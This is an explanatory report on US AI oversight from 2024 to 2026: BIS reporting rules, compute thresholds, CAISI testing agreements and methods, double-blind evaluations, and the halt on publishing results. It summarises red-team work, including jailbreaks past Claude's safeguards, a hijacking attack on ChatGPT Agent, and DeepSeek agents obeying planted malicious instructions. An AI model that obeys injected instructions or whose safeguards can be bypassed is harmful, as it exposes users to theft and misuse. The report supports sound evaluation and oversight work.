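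The requirement also had a procedural weakness. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the government cannot penalize anyone for ignoring a request for information that lacks a valid approval number from the White House budget office. BIS planned to reuse its general approval for industry surveys. It describes those surveys as covering mostly standard business topics, with "a few non-standard questions" in some cases, but nearly all the questions for AI developers would have been non-standard. The order ended before a court could settle any of these issues.

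Another objection was that the reports would attract spies. A single office would have held the training plans, security arrangements, computer locations and most alarming test results of every leading American developer. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it, eight months after sending out its first survey. The quarterly notifications were to go to an ordinary email address, although hackers had broken into the Commerce Secretary's email the year before.

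The rule limited what an attack on BIS could expose, because the required questions did not ask for model weights or source code and a company's first email had to say only what it was planning. A foreign intelligence service could also attack the developers directly, but one successful attack on BIS would have exposed information about all of them. BIS could have lowered the risk by reading the most sensitive answers at the companies' offices.

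The cost to small firms was a weaker objection. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It estimated that reporting would take all new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. Even ten times that would be a minor expense for a company that could afford 100,000 H100s. The Commerce Department's chief counsel for regulation certified that the rule would not significantly affect a substantial number of small businesses.

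The objection is stronger for biological models. Their threshold of 10^23 operations is a thousand times lower, and 100 H100s at 40% utilization would reach it in 29 days. A university laboratory or a young biotechnology company can rent that many chips. Such groups rarely employ staff to handle federal surveys, and BIS's estimate of the burden did not cover them.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, wanted the rule to require more. In its comment, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, Chaudhry (2024) asked for fuller quarterly reports that would give a more valid picture of companies' red-team results and safety practices. The institute also wanted a confidential channel for employees to tell the government what they knew, and a registry of chips to track large concentrations of hardware. Both would have addressed a gap in the proposal, which left BIS dependent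 on a company's own account of its tests. An employee could say whether a reassuring result came from a serious test, and a registry could reveal a cluster that its owner had not disclosed. But the registry would also have been another valuable target for spies.

### The revocation and the survey power today

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. BIS had not finished the rule by then. The comment period had closed the previous October, and in mid-November the entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). BIS never adopted it, so no quarterly notifications fell due.

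The revocation removed the instruction to question AI developers, but BIS kept the power to do so. That power comes from the Defense Production Act, through a 2012 order by President Obama that delegated it to the Commerce Department. BIS could therefore send developers another survey like that of January 2024 without a new executive order or regulation, as long as the Act was in force. It usually conducts its surveys at the request of other agencies, such as the Defense Department.

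The Act has had an expiry date from the start, and Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Four sections never expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) explains, but the survey power is not one of them. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025. If the proposed rule had been in effect, notifications would have been due on 15 October 2025, when BIS had no clear authority to demand them.

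Congress then extended the Act to 30 January 2026. The Congressional Research Service's updated *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports a further extension to 30 September 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* reports that a House committee approved a longer-term bill in April by 41 votes to none. On 2 September Trump signed a stopgap spending law. The National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* says the law also extends various expiring programs, until 11 December 2026 at the latest. If the Defense Production Act is among them, BIS can still compel developers to answer a survey until that extension ends, or longer if Congress acts again. If it is not, and no other law renewed the Act, the survey power ended on 30 September.

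Either way, this is a poor basis for a quarterly duty. A company that wanted to avoid a difficult question could delay its answer and hope the Act expired first.

### The threshold and the models of 2026

In a September 2024 notice, BIS said it believed that its threshold for training runs exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Its source was a public list of large models by the research group Epoch AI, although BIS had been collecting developers' own figures for months. BIS predicted that more companies would reach the threshold as the technology advanced. It also expected to revise the threshold over time and noted that this might limit the number of companies affected, which implies that it expected to raise the threshold.

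Later developments suggest the opposite. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published internal data on the company's training runs. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's computing needs. Anthropic also clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. The proposed rule counted those stages too, so the comparison is fair.

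A rule with a threshold of 10^26 would thus have required no notification for most of that year's Claude models. It might still have applied to Anthropic. In the same discussion, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 operations. One run of that size would have required Anthropic to notify BIS, which could then have asked about its "dual-use foundation models". The proposed rule defined these by what they can do, with no minimum amount of computation, so BIS could have argued that its questions covered the smaller models as well. Anthropic could have objected that BIS, in the rule's introduction, said it meant to cover only models that met its technical conditions. A developer that trained only efficient models on rented computers might have avoided the requirement altogether, since it would have had no run to report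 and perhaps no cluster in its possession.

The threshold becomes less effective as developers find ways to get more from the same computation. Nesov estimates that methods introduced in 2026 have about the same effect as tripling computing power. If so, they would cut the computation a model needs from 3 × 10^26 operations to 10^26, which could put it below the reporting line without making it any less dangerous. McCandlish expects such progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research.

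A lower threshold would help for a while. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report on McCandlish's statement, says that Anthropic called 10^26 operations a starting point when it supported California's reporting law, but has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish argued that the higher threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, outside the rules. McCandlish also said that the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes its training is unusually efficient, though it cannot see its competitors' data. A cluster at BIS's threshold would reach 10^25 operations in about three days, and 10,000 H100s would need a month. The lower threshold would therefore cover well over the 15 companies that BIS had in mind, and the cost to smaller firms would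 become a more serious objection.

Other measurements also have problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan objected that reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards, can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* cites Kaplan's data showing that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902, where lower is better) but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. A count of operations at least includes the computation used in reinforcement learning.

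Kaplan would rather combine tests of finished models with direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and place outside auditors in the companies. Officials would learn more from those methods about what a model can do, but mostly after it exists. Computation is still one of the few things a company can report six months ahead. It is therefore useful for deciding who must notify the government, even if the threshold needs frequent revision, but much less useful for deciding which models officials may ask about.

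## Voluntary model testing by the Commerce Department, 2024 to 2026

Officials can use a count of operations to decide which companies to question, but somebody has to run a model to find out what it can do. CAISI runs models under voluntary agreements. It announced the first two agreements in August 2024, two weeks before BIS published its proposed reporting rule.

### The agreements

On 29 August 2024 the center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding, which usually records what two parties intend to do and is less binding than a contract. The institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release. It would also research with each company how to measure and reduce risks,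 and would suggest safety improvements in close collaboration with its British counterpart.

The Trump administration kept these arrangements but changed their terms. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones to fit Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, identifies the earlier agreements as those with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI had been testing models all along, but Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the new agreements as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

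The 2026 agreements cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research, according to NIST. They also allow tests in classified settings and were kept flexible so that the parties could respond quickly to advances in AI. This flexibility helps testers, who cannot know what next year's models will do, but makes it harder for developers to predict what CAISI will ask for.

The announcements do not specify how long before release CAISI gets a model, which agencies may see the results, whether another part of the Commerce Department may act on them, or how a company can withdraw. The legal form of the 2026 agreements is also unclear, since NIST calls the 2024 documents memoranda of understanding but calls the later ones only "agreements". The form matters because CRADA law's strict ban on disclosure protects only what a company shares under a CRADA.

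The announcement soon disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that on Monday 11 May the link led to an error message, and later to CAISI's general site. The page had described reviews for cyberattack vulnerabilities, risks of military misuse and other national-security flaws, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. Transformer notes that the department gave no explanation. The text of the announcement survives, so the public lost little information about the terms, but it no longer had an official page confirming that the agreements stood.

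### How a test runs

The American and British institutes published two technical reports in late 2024 that describe a test from start to finish. The developer first gives the testers access to a model for a limited period before release. This version may differ from the one customers will use. Developers often remove or reduce its safeguards on purpose, and it may also be unfinished. The early version of OpenAI's o1 that the institutes tested lacked some of the protections planned for the public release and had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. The testers adapted their software to help it recover from errors, and warned that a better-adjusted version might score higher.

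A badly designed test can make a dangerous model look harmless, so the testers first try out a "development set" of tasks and read the results by hand. They look for faults in the test that hold the model back, such as a confusing prompt, and correct them before running the full set. With o1, some faults remained after the full run, so they repeated the whole cycle.

For tasks such as hacking, the testers' software turns the model into an agent. It sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model replies with a command, which the software runs on a virtual computer with no connection to real targets. The software includes the result in its next message, and the cycle repeats until the model succeeds or runs out of steps. In the American hacking tests, o1 could send 100 messages per attempt and had ten attempts at each task. For the main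 score, a task counted as solved if any of the ten attempts worked. This is a sensible way to measure danger because a real attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked and try again if it hasn't.

An automatic score does not show whether a task resembles real work, so CAISI brings in people who do that work. In November 2024 it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The Defense Department's members included the NSA, and the Energy Department's included ten national laboratories. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. They contribute experts and equipment, develop new tests and carry out joint risk assessments. Their work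 covers nuclear security, conventional weapons, cyberattacks, biology and chemistry.

In the o1 test, specialists from the NSA and CISA read transcripts of the model's hacking attempts and assessed how hard and realistic the tasks were. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. Borrowing experts partly makes up for CAISI's small size and gives other agencies, such as the NSA, an early look at the models.

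Some tests need a classified setting because the questions or the correct answers are secret. A weapons expert cannot easily check a model's advice on building a nuclear device without using classified facts. NIST's announcement says that the agreements allow such tests, but not how many, if any, have been run.

The institutes gave both companies their initial findings before the models came out. Each developer decided whether to release its model, and both reports carry a disclaimer that the results do not indicate whether a model is safe or appropriate to release. The public learned the results four weeks after the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13 days after the release of o1. In its safety report on o1, OpenAI mentioned the government tests but did not include their results.

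### The joint tests of late 2024

Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI released o1 on 5 December. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested Sonnet in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) then tested o1 in the first three. Each institute ran its own tests and compared each new model with others already on the market. Both models are long out of date, but the two reports remain a useful, detailed public record of what the agreements produced.

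| Test | Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking tasks at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models (100% = best human improvement) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

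Most of these figures also appear in two NIST summaries for general readers, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The o1 summary gives 36% instead of 46% for the British hacking tasks, perhaps because someone copied the number from the Sonnet summary.

The percentages look more precise than they are. Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 American hacking challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. The institutes measured uncertainty with the standard error, which shows how much a score would typically vary if they had drawn a different set of similar tasks. For Sonnet it comes to

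√(0.325 × 0.675 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.074, or about 7 percentage points.

All the models attempted the same challenges, which makes comparisons between them somewhat more reliable than this figure suggests, but a difference of one challenge still means very little. The result for o1 is more informative because it solved all 15 challenges that any comparison model had solved, plus three more, all involving cryptography. Officials had therefore learned of a specific new skill before the public had the model.

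A change in the British scores is harder to explain. In December the testers compared o1 with Sonnet and the three older models from the previous report. If they ran all four both times, the best score among those four on the apprentice-level tasks rose from at most 36% in November to 46% in December. The models were the same and the tasks appear to have been too, so the testers probably improved their software or allowed more attempts. The rise is as large as o1's lead in the American hacking test. An official who compared scores from different months without checking the method could easily conclude that a model was more dangerous when only the testing had improved.

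The American biology tests used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical research. Without tools, Sonnet did much worse than human experts on nearly every kind of question, but with access to biology software it did better than the experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. The British institute also tested both models in biology but did not publish its findings.

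The American testers used publicly available jailbreaks to get past Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most cases. The British testers, who also used private methods, got past them routinely. Anthropic had the institutes' initial findings before it released the model. NIST pointed out that other companies' models had similar weaknesses and that developers have additional ways to prevent misuse. The release was therefore not necessarily reckless, but it shows that a poor test result obliged a company to do little.

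Both reports also warn that their scores may understate what the models can do. The testers had limited time with each model and spent far less on each task than it would have cost to pay a person to do it. Users with more time or money could probably get better results, so a government using these scores to rule out a danger could overlook a real one.

### The fixes of 2025

In 2025 the testers worked more closely with the companies and spent more time looking for flaws that engineers could fix. One target was ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system worked, and that the team later attacked the released product.

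CAISI's team found two new security flaws. At first it thought other protections would stop attackers from using them. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the combined attack worked about half the time. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. CAISI might never have found them if its access had ended on the day of release.

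UK AISI worked on OpenAI's protections against biological misuse from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of the safeguards, models without some of their protections, internal policy documents and the reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI also stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. The two teams met about once a week. When the testers found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the testers tried again. They submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to changes in the product, the enforcement of its rules and the training of its filters. By the end, according to OpenAI, it took sophisticated methods to find an attack that worked across many harmful requests, and anyone developing one would have triggered so many warnings that they would probably have lost their account.

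Anthropic cooperated to a similar extent. According to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave the testers models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. It also shared the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses, detailed lists of forbidden requests and live scores from the filters that screen conversations. This information helped the testers concentrate on promising targets, and they found several ways to get disguised harmful requests past the filters. Anthropic patched some of the flaws, but one attack exposed such a general weakness that the company restructured its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack.

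The companies are the main source for all this. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) is a short statement that refers readers to the two companies' posts for details, and UK AISI also referred readers to them. A company has little reason to mention a flaw it decided not to fix, so the posts probably give a flattering picture. Anthropic also mostly credits the American and British testers together, so readers can't tell who found what. Still, the posts describe specific flaws and repairs, and both institutes endorsed the posts by referring readers to them.

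NIST counts more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. These include tests before and after release, and NIST does not say how many different models they covered. The total therefore shows that CAISI did a lot of testing, but not how often its findings changed a product.

### Testing without giving up secrets

The testing in 2025 depended on companies' willingness to share a great deal with the testers. Testers also have information to protect, especially their questions. If CAISI sends questions to a model on the developer's computers, the developer can in principle read them, and even an honest developer might accidentally train its next model on them. If the developer sends the model weights to CAISI instead, a single break-in there could let someone steal the model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements neglect the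 testers' privacy in particular.

In March 2026 CAISI signed a CRADA with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops open-source software for computing on data that its owners will not share. They planned to use OpenMined's program PySyft to study how to test AI systems when the model, the data or the questions must stay confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) presents the work as research that could lead to voluntary standards, and mentions no test of a frontier model.

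The method relies on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that an enclave encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. The company that owns the computer therefore cannot read them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe in *Double Blind Evals* how the enclave can also prove what software it is running. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, and the chip uses them to sign a digital fingerprint of its software. Both parties compare this fingerprint with the one they expect. If someone has changed even one line of the program, the fingerprints will not match and neither party will send its data.

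To run a test, the developer and the tester agree to work together, and one of them rents the enclave. Whoever rents it can switch it off but has no other special powers. Both check the fingerprint. They may exchange imitation models or questions so each can make sure its code works with the other's. Each then uploads its real material through an encrypted connection, along with the code it wants to run. The enclave runs the code only after both have approved it, sends the results to whoever the parties have chosen, and shuts down.

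| | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | An imitation of the test, the parts of the tester's code that are not blacked out, and the results if the parties agree | The real questions |
| Tester | An imitation of the model, the parts of the developer's code that are not blacked out, and the results | The model weights |
| Secure enclave | The weights, the questions, the answers and all the code | Nothing relevant to the test |
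| Owner of the computer | Encrypted data, and how long the machine runs | The weights, questions and answers |

A developer may black out code to avoid revealing how its software runs the model, but the hidden code could copy the tester's questions and send them out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues propose letting the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. These are basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that cannot send anything out of the enclave. The tester does not learn how the developer combines them, but knows that the combination cannot leak the questions.

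OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic tried an early version in 2024. They used harmless substitutes, the old public model GPT-2 and five questions from a public biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. The computers took 1 minute and 11 seconds to transfer the data, run the test and return the results. The participants used the rest of the time to prepare and approve the test. This version also left the model's design visible to the researcher, which did not matter for GPT-2 but would for a secret model.

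In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first such test of a commercial company's own model in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on unpublished questions from the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the questions or answers, and the testers could not see the model's weights.

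The protection in this test was weaker than an enclave is designed to provide. An enclave is meant to keep its contents secret unless the computer's owner and the chip's maker work together to break it. Here Google owned both the model and the computer, and its own services signed and checked the fingerprint. Some of Google's code for running the model was also proprietary, and the engineers judged that rewriting it with public functions would be too much work. AVERI therefore could not inspect everything, and accepted the setup knowing this. It had to trust Google more than a tester would if the enclave belonged to a third company and ran only code that both sides could check.

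Other leaks are possible even if everyone is honest. *Attestable Audits* (2025) lists several known kinds of attack on enclaves, including side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from indirect signs such as how long a calculation takes. The risk may grow with the size of the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single Nvidia H100, but the largest models need many chips, and the timing of messages between them could reveal something about the model's design. The results can also reveal secrets. The developer can learn from a score roughly how hard the test was, and a tester who reads thousands of answers learns about the model's behavior without seeing its weights.

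CAISI could use the method for fixed sets of sensitive questions, such as DualChem or questions that draw on classified facts. The method would help less with the kind of testing that led to repairs in 2025. Testers found many of the flaws because OpenAI and Anthropic had explained their defenses, and the companies could fix the flaws because the testers showed them exactly what had gone wrong. A developer that receives only a score has little idea what to change.

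### Money, staff and credit

The $10 million a year for CAISI reported in the Associated Press story carried by ABC News covers only its regular funding. That money is part of $55 million that Congress provided for NIST's AI work, according to a letter from U.S. House members (2026). Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it also counts part of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for technology projects. The loan covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026, according to the think tank IFP, so about $5 million of it belongs to each year.

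The two figures also explain why estimates of Britain's budget advantage differ. The Associated Press reports that UK AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget, and Transformer reports almost six times. Eight times $10 million is $80 million, and six times $15 million is $90 million, so the two outlets roughly agree on what Britain spends. NIST has proposed in a budget presentation to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027, and a House bill would provide $20 million a year, but either amount would still be well below UK AISI's budget.

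UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, according to Transformer. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a figure of roughly 100 employees for UK AISI, which would put CAISI at around 30. But UK AISI reports more than 100 technical staff, in addition to its policy and operations teams, so CAISI may be somewhat larger. CAISI was not growing quickly. According to NIST (2026), neither the team that assesses frontier models nor the team that manages the agreements with developers was hiring at the end of September 2026.

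CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST then ran the center as acting director. UK AISI also has only an interim director, but he previously led AI work at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, and the institute's chief technology officer advises the prime minister. UK AISI's findings therefore have a more direct route than CAISI's to people who can act on them.

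Developers have recently given the British testers more public credit than CAISI. Transformer found that the reports accompanying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed multiple vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. The Star reports that UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. CAISI may have found vulnerabilities that were not made public, since developers choose what to include in these reports, a classified finding could not appear in one, and the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its own assessments in June 2026.

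In 2025 OpenAI credited CAISI with finding two flaws and UK AISI with finding more than a dozen, but these counts do not measure the flaws' importance. CAISI's two could have given an attacker control of a user's session. Resources probably still explain much of the difference in the counts. UK AISI could spend months on one company's biological safeguards, while CAISI, with perhaps a third of the staff, has agreements with five developers and also has to test foreign models.

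## What the testing center published and why it stopped

The public knows more about CAISI's tests of Chinese models than about its tests of American ones. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the center to study leading Chinese models and publish evaluations of them. CAISI published the first on 30 September 2025.

### Five evaluations of Chinese models

The first evaluation compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard tests. The largest differences were in security. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious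 instructions that an attacker had planted in their work. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

At least four more evaluations followed. CAISI examined Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) examined DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) examined a model from a Beijing company. The last, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), was a joint report on Moonshot's next model.

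| Date | Chinese models | American models in the comparison | A main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | 50.5% on one hacking benchmark, against 66.7% for Opus 4 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | Overall ability similar to that of GPT-5, released eight months earlier |
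| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 21% on a benchmark for writing exploits, against 57% for Mythos Preview |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Not named | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, against 28.5 |

Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the first report made it clear that "American AI dominates". His department promotes American technology, which gave readers some reason to doubt that it would publish less favorable results, but it later published one on cost. In 2025, CAISI had found that one American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. When CAISI repeated the comparison in 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its American rival on five of seven benchmarks.

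### Measuring the gap

To estimate how far one country's models trail another's, CAISI uses a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and assumes that

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

It then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the record of which model solved which task. It reports abilities on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). If DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

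A single number for ability doesn't show how much the gap between two models varies by subject. DeepSeek V4 Pro came within three points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests, but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a programming test, 46% to 79% on abstract puzzles and 32% to 71% on hacking challenges. Most of the gap therefore comes from three benchmarks. The questions in the first two are not public, so outsiders cannot check them, and CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the tasks. DeepSeek's own report used different benchmarks, on which the model seemed only about two months behind. CAISI's estimate deserves more trust because CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and because a developer cannot easily train a model on secret questions.

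The lag also depends on the subject. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to an American model released six months earlier. In hacking, which matters more to anyone defending a network, CAISI found it similar to an American model released only four months earlier.

The comparison of safeguards has a different weakness. CAISI tested the American models as customers get them, including their filters. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may add to its online service, and acknowledged that testing that service might give different results. This is slightly unfair to Z.ai's product but a reasonable measure of the danger, since an attacker can download the model and run it without those filters, or retrain it to stop refusing altogether.

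The Kimi K3 report is the thinnest. Its estimate of the model's overall hacking ability rests on one benchmark of 41 tasks, all involving flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. The report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on that benchmark without explaining why CAISI's earlier report on GLM-5.2 gave 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack once in ten attempts, but on a network with no active defenders. The report also does not name the American models, so a company could not use their average score to choose between them. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) puts the average for the top American models at 76.2%, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3.

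### Why open models were easier to report on

Most of the Chinese models were open-weight, meaning anyone could download their weights. CAISI got GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a public website, and checked its setup by reproducing some of Z.ai's own scores. CAISI needed no permission and received no secrets, and anyone with enough chips could repeat the public tests. Kimi K3 was a partial exception because CAISI tested a hosted version a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights, which limited the tests it could run.

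CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but the public has seen the results of only a few. CAISI needs the developer's consent to test unreleased American models, and a company might withdraw it if published results embarrassed it. CAISI may also have promised confidentiality, and some tests may involve classified information.

Despite these obstacles, the GLM-5.2 report includes scores for a restricted American model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had initially given it to only about 40 organizations because of its hacking capabilities. CAISI had tested it with the model's outer safeguards switched off to measure the most it could do.

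When CAISI doesn't publish its findings, the public depends largely on what companies choose to repeat. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, quotes Anthropic's statement that CAISI researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Anthropic said this while it was trying to get its models back on the market. Without a report from CAISI, outsiders could not see what the researchers had tested or whether they had reservations, and a company would be unlikely to announce an unfavorable verdict.

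### The instruction to stop

On 9 June 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out Executive Order 14409, signed a week earlier. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The officials, who included National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, were increasingly worried that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. A White House spokeswoman told the newspaper only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

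Rivalry between agencies may also have played a part. The order divided responsibility for testing among several security agencies and gave CAISI no central role. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* cites reports at the time that attributed this to officials who wanted the traditional national-security agencies in charge. The *Journal*'s unnamed sources said some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The security agencies' supporters also disagreed with each other. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes a clash between Cairncross, who thought the Treasury had become too involved, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. The security worry was probably genuine, but because the pause was tied to the progress of an executive order, it looks more like a decision about who speaks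 for the government than a response to one dangerous finding.

CAISI published both July evaluations after the halt, so the halt was less complete than some accounts suggest. Perhaps the instruction covered only reports on American models, or officials made an exception for Chinese ones. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July but gives the company's market value on 17 July, so CAISI either released it late or revised it. The Kimi K3 assessment seems to be the last evaluation CAISI has published. In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

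Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, argued in a letter published on 26 June that open findings help other researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He accepted that the NSA should have a leading role in cybersecurity, but wanted CAISI to work alongside it and publish "to the extent possible". On 3 August five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials to ask which agencies judged the risks of a model, what CAISI's role was and whether independent experts could help with the benchmarks (Senator Schiff's office, 2026). They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days.

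Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, asked Lutnick to explain by 1 September why the government had blocked CAISI's reports (Khanna, 2026). The August letters seem to have received no public reply.

Khanna also complained that CAISI no longer published findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship, although the AI Action Plan had told it to publish them "as appropriate". In December 2025 the center had reported that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when it was questioned in Chinese and 7% in English. Censorship results were already missing from the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation of 1 May, so the June instruction does not explain the omission.

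### Results that need secrecy and results that do not

The best reason for secrecy is that describing a flaw before the developer fixes it would give attackers a working method. This reason no longer applies once the flaw is fixed. OpenAI publicly described the flaws in ChatGPT Agent after repairing them. A general weakness may take months to fix, so an agency would have to decide case by case how long to wait before publishing.

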